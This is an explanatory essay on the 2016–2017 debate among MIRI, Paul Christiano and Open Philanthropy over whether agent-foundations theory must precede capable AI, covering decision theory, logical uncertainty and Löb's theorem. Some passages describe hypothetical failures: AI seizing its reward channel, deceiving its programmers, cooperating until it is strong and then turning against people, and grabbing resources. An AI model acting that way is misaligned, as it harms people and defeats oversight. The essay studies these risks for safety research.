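# The 2016–2017 debate over whether highly reliable agent design can be deferred

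## What was the debate about, and who took part?

Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) is mathematical research that tries to describe, completely and from stated principles, how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, pursued it as a way of making future AI systems safe. In 2016 and 2017, MIRI, the researcher Paul Christiano and the funder Open Philanthropy publicly debated whether this theory had to exist before anyone built highly capable AI. MIRI held that it did. Christiano thought that people could make AI systems safe without it, and that those systems could then work out whatever part of the theory still mattered. Open Philanthropy, which had to decide how much money the work deserved, doubted most of MIRI's case but paid for some of the research.

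All the participants shared the goal of alignment. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. In their example of misalignment, a system built to cure cancer steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps test subjects. Its designers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but "without doing anything bad" relies on a great deal of shared human knowledge that nobody wrote down.

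Soares and Fallenstein divide AI alignment into three parts: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, finding goals worth giving it, and keeping it open to correction, since its programmers will make mistakes. They call the first part highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Solving it completely would not settle which goals the agent should have. The three parts make up MIRI's agent foundations agenda, and four of the agenda's six research topics fall under HRAD.

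### The parties

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy says MIRI turned to technical research in 2013, the year it took its present name. By 2016 Nate Soares was executive director, and he and Benya Fallenstein had written the agenda that defined HRAD. In Open Philanthropy's view, the staff had very little hands-on experience of machine learning, except for Jessica Taylor, a recent hire. She later wrote the posts that compared MIRI's reasons with Christiano's.

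Christiano is harder to place on one side. He had worked with MIRI, and Soares and Fallenstein cite his MIRI technical report on reasoning without unlimited deductive power, as well as a paper he wrote with Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and others about programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. Meanwhile, on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, he was developing a different approach, in which an AI system takes direction from human approval instead of pursuing a distant goal of its own.

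He was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and helped judge work he disagreed with. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to submit papers mostly by newer staff, partly to keep his earlier collaborations out of the review. He had thought about these questions longer than Open Philanthropy's other advisers had, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. MIRI (2016) still listed him at UC Berkeley when it announced its first grant from Open Philanthropy in September 2016, though accounts of the debate usually place him at OpenAI, where he was in 2017.

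Staff from the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell ran Open Philanthropy as a joint project. Three of them evaluated MIRI. Holden Karnofsky was executive director. Nick Beckstead, whose main field was scientific research, led the grant investigation. Daniel Dewey ran the programme on risks from advanced AI and did the most to find out what MIRI's theory was supposed to achieve.

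### The sequence of events

The argument had a long prehistory. Karnofsky published a critique of MIRI in 2012, to which Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, also of MIRI, replied that summer, and MIRI lists three more public exchanges between October 2013 and February 2014. Those ranged over MIRI's strategy, existential risk and philanthropy. The dispute about HRAD in particular runs from the agenda to the second grant:

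- 23 December 2014: MIRI released the agenda with a short post, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Its title was then "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests"; the version that most people now read has "Agent Foundations" in its title.
- May 2016: MIRI announced a second research programme, on systems descended from the machine learning of the day. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set it out that summer. MIRI kept the older agenda running beside it.
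- August 2016: Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000, despite "strong reservations" about the research. The month comes from the grant record, Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). MIRI announced the money on 6 September and linked to the reviews, which it described as generally negative.
- By mid-February 2017: Taylor had published two posts, one on why Christiano and MIRI were pursuing different research and one on the motives for HRAD. MIRI linked to both in its February newsletter, which calls Christiano an OpenAI researcher.
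- Mid-2017: Dewey published his own assessment of HRAD, with rough probabilities that it would help, and Soares answered him in the comments.
- October 2017: Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3,750,000 over three years. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) it explained the increase largely by one very favourable outside review of MIRI's newest result, and said that it remained sceptical of the research overall.

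### What HRAD was meant to describe

HRAD began from the faults of two existing ideal models of intelligence. Ray Solomonoff proposed the first, Solomonoff induction, in 1964. A predictor sees a string of bits one at a time and guesses the next. It considers every computer program that could produce the string, drops those that the data contradict, and weights the rest by length, roughly halving the weight for each extra bit. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, adds action. In each turn the agent reads an input and writes an output, choosing the outputs that it expects to bring the most reward. Neither model could run on a real computer, because both need unlimited computation.

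Soares and Fallenstein valued both models but thought them inadequate. Each model puts the agent outside the world it studies, connected to it by a channel, while a real AI system is hardware inside that world. AIXI's reward also depends only on its inputs, so an agent that scores well has reason to seize control of the input channel and ignore what its makers wanted done in the world. Dewey accepted most of these criticisms but doubted that a better ideal model would help anyone build a safe system.

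The agenda divides the missing theory into four topics.

Epistemology, which Soares and Fallenstein call "realistic world-models", concerns how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. One difficulty is specifying which possible worlds the agent might be in. Another is connecting the agent's goals to its model of the world. Suppose engineers build a system to increase the amount of diamond in the world, and define diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. If the system's best model of physics is quantum mechanical, that model may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to an atom. Although the goal is clear, the agent still needs a rule for finding diamond in a model that describes the world in other terms.

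Decision theory is the study of which available action is best. The obvious method is to work out what would happen after each action and take the one with the best result. This is difficult for an agent that is a fixed program, because it will in fact take only one action and so needs a way to reason about what would happen if the same program did something else. The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If a program plays against an exact copy of itself, ordinary causal reasoning leads it to treat the copy's move as fixed, since neither player can physically affect the other, and to defect. The copy does the same, and both do worse than if they had cooperated. But the two always make the same move, so the real choice is between joint cooperation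 and joint defection. MIRI wanted a theory that gets this right and also covers less exact cases, such as an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language or one that matches the agent's move only 98 per cent of the time.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already believes but that take too long to work out. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a ball dropped into a box that has two holes at the bottom and an elaborate chain of levers and ramps inside. A person who has the full blueprint may still be unable to tell which hole the ball will come out of, because tracing its path takes too long. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows the blueprint also knows everything that follows from it. Real reasoners are in this person's position nearly all the time, for instance whenever they try to predict what a piece of software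 will do. MIRI wanted to know which probabilities they should assign while they remain uncertain.

Vingean reflection, named after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning reliably about an agent more capable than oneself. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an AI that serves as a general. Engineers might prove that the drone's software obeys its rules of engagement. The general runs a whole war and devises plans the engineers would never have thought of, so nobody can check it by listing its moves in advance. An AI system that designs a smarter successor faces the same problem, because if it could work out everything the successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. It has to base its trust on general facts about how the successor reasons, and a well-known theorem of mathematical logic rules out the most obvious way of establishing those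 facts.

A finished HRAD would combine these four pieces into one description of an agent, something like a repaired AIXI, ignoring efficiency. Soares and Fallenstein expected engineers to use this description as a standard for judging whether the shortcuts in a practical system were safe, rather than as something to run. Without it, engineers would have to rely on intuition.

### Three ways to defer it

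Deferral means leaving these problems unsolved until after capable AI exists. People recommended it for three different reasons, which make different predictions.

The simplest argument for deferral is that the theory will prove unnecessary. People reason tolerably well without a finished decision theory, and an AI system that learned to reason as they do, or in ways they approve of, might not need one either. Most of the advisers Open Philanthropy consulted leaned this way, in that they did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. Some thought solutions would still be useful, though hard to reach.

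Someone can also accept that parts of the theory may matter but propose waiting to find out which. On this view, weaker AI systems will fail while people can still switch them off, and those failures will show researchers what they don't yet understand. This works only if the informative failures happen early and someone recognises what they mean. Dewey relied partly on this argument, though he accepted that some failures would appear only in very capable systems.

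Another form of deferral is inheritance. On this view, the theory is needed, perhaps all of it, but humans need not produce it because aligned AI systems can take over the research. Christiano is the person most closely associated with this form. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* he agrees that reasoning under logical uncertainty raises open philosophical questions, so his case for waiting did not depend on dismissing them.

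MIRI had considered from the start whether some of the research could be left to AI systems. The first version of its agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, has a section headed "Research that Cannot be Delegated". In the later version, Soares and Fallenstein concede that "not all parts of the problem must be solved in advance", and that early smarter-than-human systems could do some of the work if people can trust the results. So both sides expected machines to do some of the research, but they disagreed about how much theory was needed to build the first machine that could be trusted to do it.

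Participants often combined the three reasons. Dewey, for example, argued mainly that AI systems which learn their reasoning from humans would leave HRAD little to add, and then that if this was wrong, early failures would probably reveal the mistake. That is a sensible enough plan, but its claims need to be assessed separately because the same observation can support one and count against another. If engineers traced a serious failure in an early system to its handling of logical uncertainty, and fixed it in time, this would be good evidence that people can learn from failures and evidence against the view that the theory is unnecessary. Years of good behaviour from AI systems that nobody understands in HRAD's terms would suggest that systems of that strength can do without the theory, but would be little evidence of whether they could develop it. An AI system that proved important new theorems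 about decision theory would show that machines have the ability that inheritance requires, though people would still need some reason to believe that the system was aligned when they gave it the work.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a later interview summary, describes many of his disagreements with MIRI as still "messy" and not yet precise.

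## Why did MIRI think the theory had to come before capable AI?

Dewey and Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who were not convinced by MIRI's case, gave the clearest short statement of it in their own words, in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017). Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours on conversations and drafts, trying to write down a more detailed argument, but the detailed versions did not seem to capture MIRI's views and did not persuade the staff. Soares had already taken part of the blame in October 2016, when MIRI answered questions from the public (MIRI, 2016). He said that he had overestimated how many concepts he and Open Philanthropy shared, and that this had "burned a lot of time".

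### The basic case

Dewey and Karnofsky's version has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions don't really know what they are doing, and will probably make many mistakes.
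3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced system are likely to make it catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers without such a description will therefore probably cause a catastrophe. They should first understand deeply what they are building, and the description is the place to start.

As Dewey understood it, MIRI, or at least Soares and Yudkowsky, thought that catastrophic harm was very likely unless researchers made significant progress on many of HRAD's problems. They allowed that another approach might make HRAD unnecessary, but they knew of none.

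Dewey thought the four-step argument was about "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody can list in advance but that people who understand their subject tend to avoid. The steps do not cover logical uncertainty, decision theory or any particular way for a system to fail. He compared HRAD to basic science, in which researchers pursue a question because they find the lack of an explanation unsatisfying, and gave Faraday and Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing as examples. Such work has often uncovered important truths that would have been hard to predict. Engineers can then use it to state what a system will do in which circumstances, and to design better tests.

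Dewey accepted much of this argument. He agreed that some systems will reach a point after which nobody can intervene, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system unless they have some description of what it is doing that makes them confident in it. But he doubted that HRAD would supply this description. He therefore disagreed mostly with the end of step 4, which treats a general need for understanding as a reason to begin with one particular theory.

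### Soares's corrections

Soares replied in the comments that this was a decent summary, and then changed it in several ways.

Soares reworded step 3 to say that many mistakes that look small early in the design process lead to systems that are extremely difficult to align later. He compared them to a choice the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special null character instead of recording the text's length at the start. A program that copies the text keeps going until it meets the null character, so if the character is missing, or the text is longer than the programmer expected, the program runs on into memory it should not touch. Soares pointed out that this choice was still a major source of security vulnerabilities decades later. The decision was hard to reverse because C worked and people had built a great deal on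 top of it.

He also denied that the code of an advanced AI system would have to be free of bugs or "literally proven-safe" before anyone ran it. He expected any large piece of software to contain plenty of trivial flaws. The year before, MIRI had similarly said that it did not generally think in terms of proving an AI system friendly. It thought the main challenges lay more in design, such as working out which properties an aligned system should have, than in verification. The misunderstanding was natural because MIRI published so much formal logic. One commenter under Dewey's post suggested that HRAD would appeal to people who wanted to reduce the risk to almost zero, since logic and mathematics seem to be the only routes to extremely high certainty. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that this was not one of its researchers' reasons for doing the work.

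The largest change concerned the effects of a serious design flaw, which Soares did not expect to be catastrophic in most cases. Most likely, the system wouldn't work. Another likely result was a system so obviously misaligned that its developers would see that deploying it was a very bad idea. If a safety-conscious team trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, asked MIRI how its project would fail, MIRI would answer that the team might never get the system to work, or might easily see that it was misaligned but be unable to work out how to align it "in any reasonable amount of time".

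This argument is rather different from the one Dewey and Karnofsky wrote down. Their version suggests a flaw that nobody notices until it is too late, while Soares describes a careful team with a visible problem and a deadline. Such a team can stop, so a catastrophe needs some further cause, such as the team losing patience or a less careful competitor going ahead. Soares and Fallenstein had written in the first version of the agenda that teams could have incentives to cut corners if people learn to build very capable systems before they learn to align them. In Soares's version, the theory has to come early mainly because it takes a long time to develop. He thought designers would find it particularly hard to put together a way of directing a system's thinking at the right problems "from scratch late in development", and that without the theory they would fall back on guesswork and trial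 and error in many key decisions.

### Which failures would the theory prevent?

Soares put less weight on unknown unknowns than Dewey had. He said MIRI often focused on kinds of failure it thought were easy to foresee. But it chose basic research problems whose solutions would help people understand AGI systems in general, and so help with many failures at once, rather than matching each problem to a failure.

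Soares's example was logical uncertainty. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will have to deal with it, along with ordinary uncertainty about facts. He argued that developers need a broad understanding of how a system reasons about the world if they want to be sure that its internal processes are working towards the intended goals. MIRI studied logical uncertainty for this reason, not because anyone had pictured a particular disaster that would strike developers who lacked a theory of it.

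Dewey found this confusing and asked for one or two examples of a foreseeable failure that some HRAD topic addressed. MIRI seemed to him to have explicitly chosen logical uncertainty without thinking about concrete failures, and before Soares commented, he had understood HRAD to work that way.

MIRI's answer in the thread listed three kinds of failure that it considered predictable:

- A system may look for solutions at the extreme edges of what its instructions allow.
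- The quantity that a system optimises may track what its designers want while the system is weak and come apart from it once the system is strong.
- A system that models what its programmers believe may have reason to mislead them, if false beliefs on their part help it to reach its goal.

MIRI argued that a basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning, which concerns what would happen if an agent acted differently, would help people understand the first AGI systems in a general way. People who understood those systems better would be more likely to build ones that avoided deception, extreme solutions and unstable goals. MIRI conceded that there was usually no simple relationship between an open problem and a failure, but said it would have had different research priorities if it had expected very different failures.

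Dewey got his list of failures, but not the specific account he wanted of how theory would help prevent each one. The explanation for every item was that people would understand the system better. Nobody in the exchange described a design that would fail in one of these ways without a theory of counterfactuals and succeed with it. Basic science is often like this. A mathematician working on the theory of computation in the 1930s could not have named the software faults it would help to prevent. Still, a funder had little to check, because an early AI system could fail badly or work well for years without showing whether MIRI had been right about HRAD.

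Another commenter had a more modest view of what HRAD might achieve. Software is hard to get right when several processes share the same data, because they may change it in the wrong order or wait for each other forever. Computer scientists developed temporal logic, which lets designers state requirements precisely, such as that a process that requests a resource will eventually get it, and then check a design against them. Temporal logic doesn't address memory use or the user interface. The commenter suggested that HRAD might similarly yield precise requirements for one part of an AI system without describing the whole system. Dewey called this an interesting comparison. But people who use temporal logic can name the faults it helps them avoid.

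### Reasoning that designers do not understand

In her post on the motives for HRAD, Jessica Taylor gives a more definite reason to fear AI systems that work in ways nobody understands. The post grew out of conversations with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and, later, with Soares. Taylor divides an AI system's reasoning into two layers. Top-level reasoning is the reasoning that the system does in a way its designers understand, for example by running a well-understood algorithm. The top level produces subsystem reasoning, which the designers by default do not understand as an algorithm.

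AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, has both top-level and subsystem reasoning. Its designers wrote a search procedure that samples possible continuations of a game, had the program learn by playing against itself, and trained it by gradient descent, a standard method that improves a neural network through many small adjustments. All of this is top-level reasoning. The training produced, among other things, a policy network that suggests moves. This network may do something like predicting the consequences of a move, but nobody wrote down how it should do so, and whatever happens inside it is subsystem reasoning.

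In AlphaGo, the top level controls the rest of the program, and Taylor thought it explained most of the program's performance. MIRI worried about systems where this would no longer be true. As Taylor reconstructed the worry, the first AI systems capable of "pivotal acts", actions large enough to decide how the arrival of advanced AI turns out, will need to be good at consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting their results. People do this when they carry out plans that take years or foresee what others will do. On this account, because theory usually lags behind practice, ordinary AI development will produce such reasoning in subsystems found by training or search, not at the top level. The reasoning will probably come "packaged with a random goal", because subsystems with many different goals could all perform well in training. That goal will not match human interests,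 and the system will be powerful enough for the mismatch to cause a catastrophe.

MIRI hoped HRAD would interrupt this sequence early. If researchers found the principles of good consequentialist reasoning in time, designers could build such reasoning into the top level, where they could see how it worked. They would still have to direct it at the right goal, so Taylor did not present HRAD as a complete solution to alignment.

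In his comment on the post, Soares worried that people could build very capable AI without understanding good reasoning, and that such AI would be much harder to align. He thought that good consultation of the theory would help because good consequentialist reasoning has a fairly simple description, and people who knew it would be better placed to design systems in which the important reasoning happens in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He said he would be less worried "by a decent margin" if nobody could build capable AI without this understanding, which would then have to come first.

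Taylor set the argument out in steps, so readers could say which ones they doubted. Cotton-Barratt was most sceptical of the first step. He noted that AlphaGo in some sense reasons about the consequences of its moves but has no conception of consequences in the physical world, and that the first AI systems capable of pivotal acts might likewise reason well only within certain domains. Taylor was also somewhat sceptical of this step. Both were unsure whether ordinary development would leave the important reasoning in subsystems. Cotton-Barratt was somewhat inclined to think that training would push a subsystem's goal towards something reasonable. Taylor mostly disagreed, because agents with very different final goals have similar reasons to perform well.

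AlphaGo is mild evidence that designers can keep good reasoning at the top level without HRAD. The rules of Go determine which player wins from a given position if both play perfectly, but the calculation is far too long to carry out. The program is therefore dealing with a piece of logical uncertainty, and it does so very well without a general theory. Taylor acknowledged that later algorithms might handle larger pieces in the same way and be just as well understood. MIRI had a strong intuition that they would not, though she was "somewhat confused about the details". She also wrote that the choice of topics such as decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly. One commenter on Dewey's post sensibly proposed testing whether HRAD could help people understand how programs like AlphaGo might fail.

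Her post lists other possible solutions. People might do the consequentialist reasoning themselves and use limited AI systems as tools, though this could be much less effective. Or they might learn to align a "messy" system whose consequentialist reasoning stays in a subsystem. This was Christiano's programme and the subject of her other post.

### The precedents

Soares and Fallenstein's more general reason for wanting theory was that testing would not be enough. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that varies and combines the best designs found so far, to create an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Testing it in a simulation with only the features the researchers thought relevant would have missed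 the problem, because the simulation would have had no radio waves. A smarter-than-human system could find far stranger solutions, so its designers would need to know exactly what problem they wanted it to solve and why they should expect that particular system to solve it. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that the second kind of knowledge had to wait until such systems existed, but they thought researchers could work on the first immediately.

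MIRI's model was the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He was right that it was a hoax with a person hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a mechanical calculation follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a computer could in principle play perfectly by searching a tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but trees and backtracking gave programmers the concepts they needed to write practical programs and to judge whether their shortcuts made sense.

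*MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015) turned this history into a method for choosing problems. It proposed that researchers ask what they would still be unable to do if the task were far simpler, for instance if they had a computer the size of Jupiter. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. People already know how to write a program that would do very well if it had enough computing power. The program would be a limited version of AIXI, and its hypotheses would be programs that might be running the box. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best-scoring plan would probably be to break it open and change the score.

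Nobody knew how to write even a hopelessly inefficient program that would use the Jupiter-sized computer to make as much diamond as possible. The program for the box uses only the score each hypothesis predicts, without examining the hypothesis's contents. A diamond-making program would have to identify the carbon atoms in its predictions and estimate how much diamond there was. MIRI concluded that concepts were missing and that faster computers would not supply them.

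It named other theorists who had supplied missing concepts in advance. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation that proved very useful once computers existed. Andrey Kolmogorov put probability theory on a firm footing after philosophers and mathematicians had struggled for centuries with paradoxes about uncertainty. In his reply to Dewey, Soares pointed to Thomas Bayes, whose theorem describes how evidence should change a probability, and to Judea Pearl, who formalized reasoning about causes. The usefulness of their work in AI suggested to him that AI is the kind of subject that has a basic theory. He expected a good model of reasoning under logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way.

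Dewey objected that HRAD aimed at something more specific. He had found no case of anyone using a complete description of an AI system, derived from first principles, to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were very close to HRAD, and engineers did not seem to have been able to apply them. Soares found this reasonable. He thought AIXI had had limited influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as tree search and a preference for simple hypotheses. He wasn't sure whether he and Dewey disagreed about the value of principled justifications or only meant different things by "basic insights".

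Dewey has the stronger argument on one point. Search trees and Bayes's theorem became useful as separate tools that many kinds of design can use. They are good precedents for a theory of logical uncertainty that engineers could use by itself, but they give much less support to the hope of joining every piece into one complete account of an ideal agent.

### Which claims require the theory to come first?

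It is one thing to believe that HRAD would help and another to believe that it must come before capable AI. MIRI's arguments contain premises of both kinds:

| Claim | Does it support "theory helps"? | Does "theory must come first" depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Designers who understand reasoning make fewer mistakes | Yes | Yes, but it is not enough |
| Earlier theories gave engineers useful tools | Yes | No |
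| People can build very capable AI without the theory | No | Yes |
| People will be unable to correct mistakes in time | It raises the stakes | Yes |
| No other approach gives enough confidence | No | Yes |
| People cannot safely leave the theory to AI systems | No | Yes |

The precedents offer little evidence that theory has to come before application. MIRI granted that researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without any formal understanding of probability, though they would have found it harder to design highly reliable algorithms. It also described the deep learning of 2015 as advancing without theoretical foundations. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that application has often come before theory, but they argued that the order matters when mistakes can cost lives. In the first version of the agenda, they wrote that in such cases it is crucial that "the theory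 come first", and in the revised version that "certain theoretical insights" come first. The revised claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open how much of HRAD has to come first.

The best supported of the four premises about order was that people could build very capable AI without the theory. Soares and Fallenstein thought that Pearl-style causal reasoning, despite its faults, might be good enough for a smarter-than-human system, and progress in deep learning also supported the premise.

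Whether people could correct mistakes in time depended partly on how suddenly AI would improve. A commenter under Dewey's post argued that a sudden jump in ability would favour HRAD, because people would have one chance and would need to get almost everything right. Gradual progress would let them test systems, see warning signs and try different methods. Someone else replied that slow progress might not help, because a misaligned system could cooperate for as long as it depended on people and turn against them only once it was strong enough. A further reply was that if many AI systems were competing, a misaligned one might expect to lose the race, act early and reveal its misalignment. Dewey did not accept that a sudden jump would favour HRAD. He worried that trying to solve everything formally ahead of time would expose people to more risk, and preferred systems that stay open to correction.

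The premise that no other approach would work had the least support. MIRI's evidence was mainly that it had not found one. In the 2016 question session, Soares said that he and Christiano had an important disagreement about how hard it would be to align AI systems without a principled understanding of their abstract reasoning. He traced many of his disagreements with Open Philanthropy's advisers to "diverging inchoate mathematical intuitions". That explanation is honest, but it gives an outsider no way to choose between the intuitions.

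Soares and Fallenstein argued against leaving the theory to AI systems. They were happy to delegate computer vision, because a capable automated engineer could improve it even if its own vision started out poor. But delegating reasoning and decision-making would mean relying on the system's reasoning to repair that same reasoning. They thought no problem was safe to delegate to a system with incentives to deceive its programmers. They also argued that people need to understand a task before they can delegate it. Someone who knows Bayesian probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to it, but someone who does not know it can only ask for "good ways to update probabilities" and has little idea what would count as a good answer.

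Soares and Fallenstein also considered a cautious form of delegation, in which people would build a system whose decisions were "good enough", confine it to areas where they trusted it, and have it work out a better decision theory. They replied that people did not yet know enough to do this. In their view, humans needed to understand the obstacles well enough to be highly confident that the system would do the job correctly, though they did not need fully satisfactory theories of decision-making and logical uncertainty. That requirement is much smaller than finishing HRAD. MIRI's most detailed work on what such an understanding would involve concerned an agent deciding whether to trust a successor.

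## What would the theory supply? The example of trusting a successor

People already trust some machines whose actions they can't predict. The explanatory page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers ran it against Garry Kasparov without knowing which moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively.

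An AI system would need a similar belief about a smarter successor, but the usual planning methods don't allow for one. Backward induction, for example, works out the best choice at every later stage before choosing the present action, so a system that used it would have to compute all its successor's decisions in advance. MIRI therefore studied agents that prove general facts about their successors. Fallenstein and Soares concede, in an abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they chose proof because it seemed the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

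### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever component, which the designers don't fully trust, suggests another action and supplies a proof that this action will do at least as well as the default. If a simple checker finds the proof valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise, it takes the default.

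The proofs use a fixed formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a machine to check the proofs. T might be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can conclude that the agent will do at least as well as the default, without knowing which action it will choose.

Suppose the agent now considers replacing itself with a faster version that has the same checker and the same theory. It should be able to reuse the argument that satisfied its designers. Let "safe" be short for "at least as good as the default", and let □φ stand for "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. The agent would reason as follows:

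1. The successor's code shows that it will depart from the default only when T proves that its chosen action is safe.
2. So if the successor takes some action *a*, then □(*a* is safe).
3. Therefore *a* is safe.

Getting from line 2 to line 3 requires a further principle, "if □φ, then φ". The agent could do without it if it knew which action the successor would take and had the proof, because it could then check the proof itself. But a smarter successor will find actions and proofs that the agent can't foresee, so the agent needs T to prove "if □φ, then φ" for every φ that might come up. This seems a modest requirement, since the principle states only that T's theorems are true, and the agent already relies on T for everything it does.

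### Why the agent cannot have this principle

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about any theory T that has machine-checkable proofs and enough arithmetic to describe them. If T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T proves φ. So T can prove that its proofs of φ are reliable only when it can prove φ anyway.

Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, and this lets them construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". The rest takes four steps:

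1. Suppose □L. Then T proves "if □L, then φ", because that is equivalent to L. T also proves □L, because it can verify any proof that exists. Together these give a proof of φ. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so T proves "if □L, then □φ".
2. By assumption, T proves "if □φ, then φ". Joining this to step 1, T proves "if □L, then φ".
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. Step 2 then gives a proof of φ.

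If an agent trusts its own theory T in general, T proves "if □φ, then φ" for every φ. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every φ. It proves both "0 = 1" and its negation, so it is inconsistent. It also proves "it is safe to shut down the power grid". The agent's only safeguard was to require a proof before acting, and that requirement no longer rules out any action.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies the same conclusion. For the statement "0 = 1", the principle amounts to the claim that T proves no contradiction, and Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this sort cannot prove its own consistency.

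The designers could leave out the principle and give the agent plain ZFC. As far as anyone knows, the agent is then consistent, but it cannot use this argument to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even when the change is obviously harmless. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle, after a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

The obstacle also prevents a failure that Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. They imagine an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, in which case it will face the same choice again with the same code. If it trusts its future self, it can argue that the later version will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will still get pressed eventually, so waiting seems fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses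 the button. An agent using plain ZFC can't make this argument, so it presses the button at once. A satisfactory theory of successor trust would have to permit harmless rewrites but rule out endless delay.

### Successors with weaker theories

Löb's theorem does not stop a strong theory from proving that a weaker one is reliable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used this to get round the obstacle. Start with ZFC and call it T0. Add axioms which state that whatever T0 proves is true, and call the result T1. Add the same kind of axioms about T1 to get T2. Three generations of agents could then run like this:

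- The parent reasons in T2. Its axioms tell it that T1's theorems are true, so it can approve a child that acts on proofs in T1.
- The child reasons in T1. It can approve a grandchild that acts on proofs in T0.
- The grandchild reasons in T0, which has no axioms about the truth of its own theorems. It can still act, but it can't use the argument to approve another version of itself, even one that only runs faster.

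Starting with a stronger theory postpones the problem. Fallenstein and Soares note that an agent beginning with T7 gets seven rewrites, which they did not find particularly satisfactory. Each generation also has fewer axioms than its parent, even though the successors are meant to be improvements.

They thought a more promising construction was an infinite sequence of theories in which each one proves that the next is reliable, but only about a limited class of statements. The class covers claims that some checkable condition, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world", holds at every time step. Since the numbering goes up instead of down, the agent never runs out of theories and can approve rewrites indefinitely.

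By the time of a MIRI summer workshop on the subject, researchers had at least two constructions that avoided both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. The workshop summary, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, says this made it harder to see what was still wrong, so it sets out new test cases.

In one of them, an agent runs short of memory and writes a theorem in a notebook. When it reads the note a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true, because that again requires "if □φ, then φ". The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "I proved φ" as it would on φ, without formally believing φ. This solves the notebook problem in a sense but leaves the original obstacle in place.

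An agent with a strict safety requirement may prefer to destroy itself if it can't prove that its future self will meet the requirement. Some of the constructions avoid this only by having the agent rewrite itself slightly whenever it examines its own code.

In a third case, an agent faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself settle the same question. Repeating the work seems wasteful, but none of the designs could safely imitate the copy. A commenter doubted that they should, because if somebody reliable told an agent that did so that it was about to take action *a*, it would infer that *a* must be safe and take it, whatever *a* was. The summary's author responded by requiring that the copy had reached its decision independently.

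### A proof assistant that reasons about itself

The most concrete work of the period used existing software, the proof assistant HOL4, which checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language called higher-order logic (HOL). In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) connected HOL to a description of HOL written within it, the "inner HOL". Their software takes a statement and produces a theorem of the form "if the inner HOL proves this statement, then the statement is true". It is about 1,800 lines of code, with about 1,000 lines of supporting proof.

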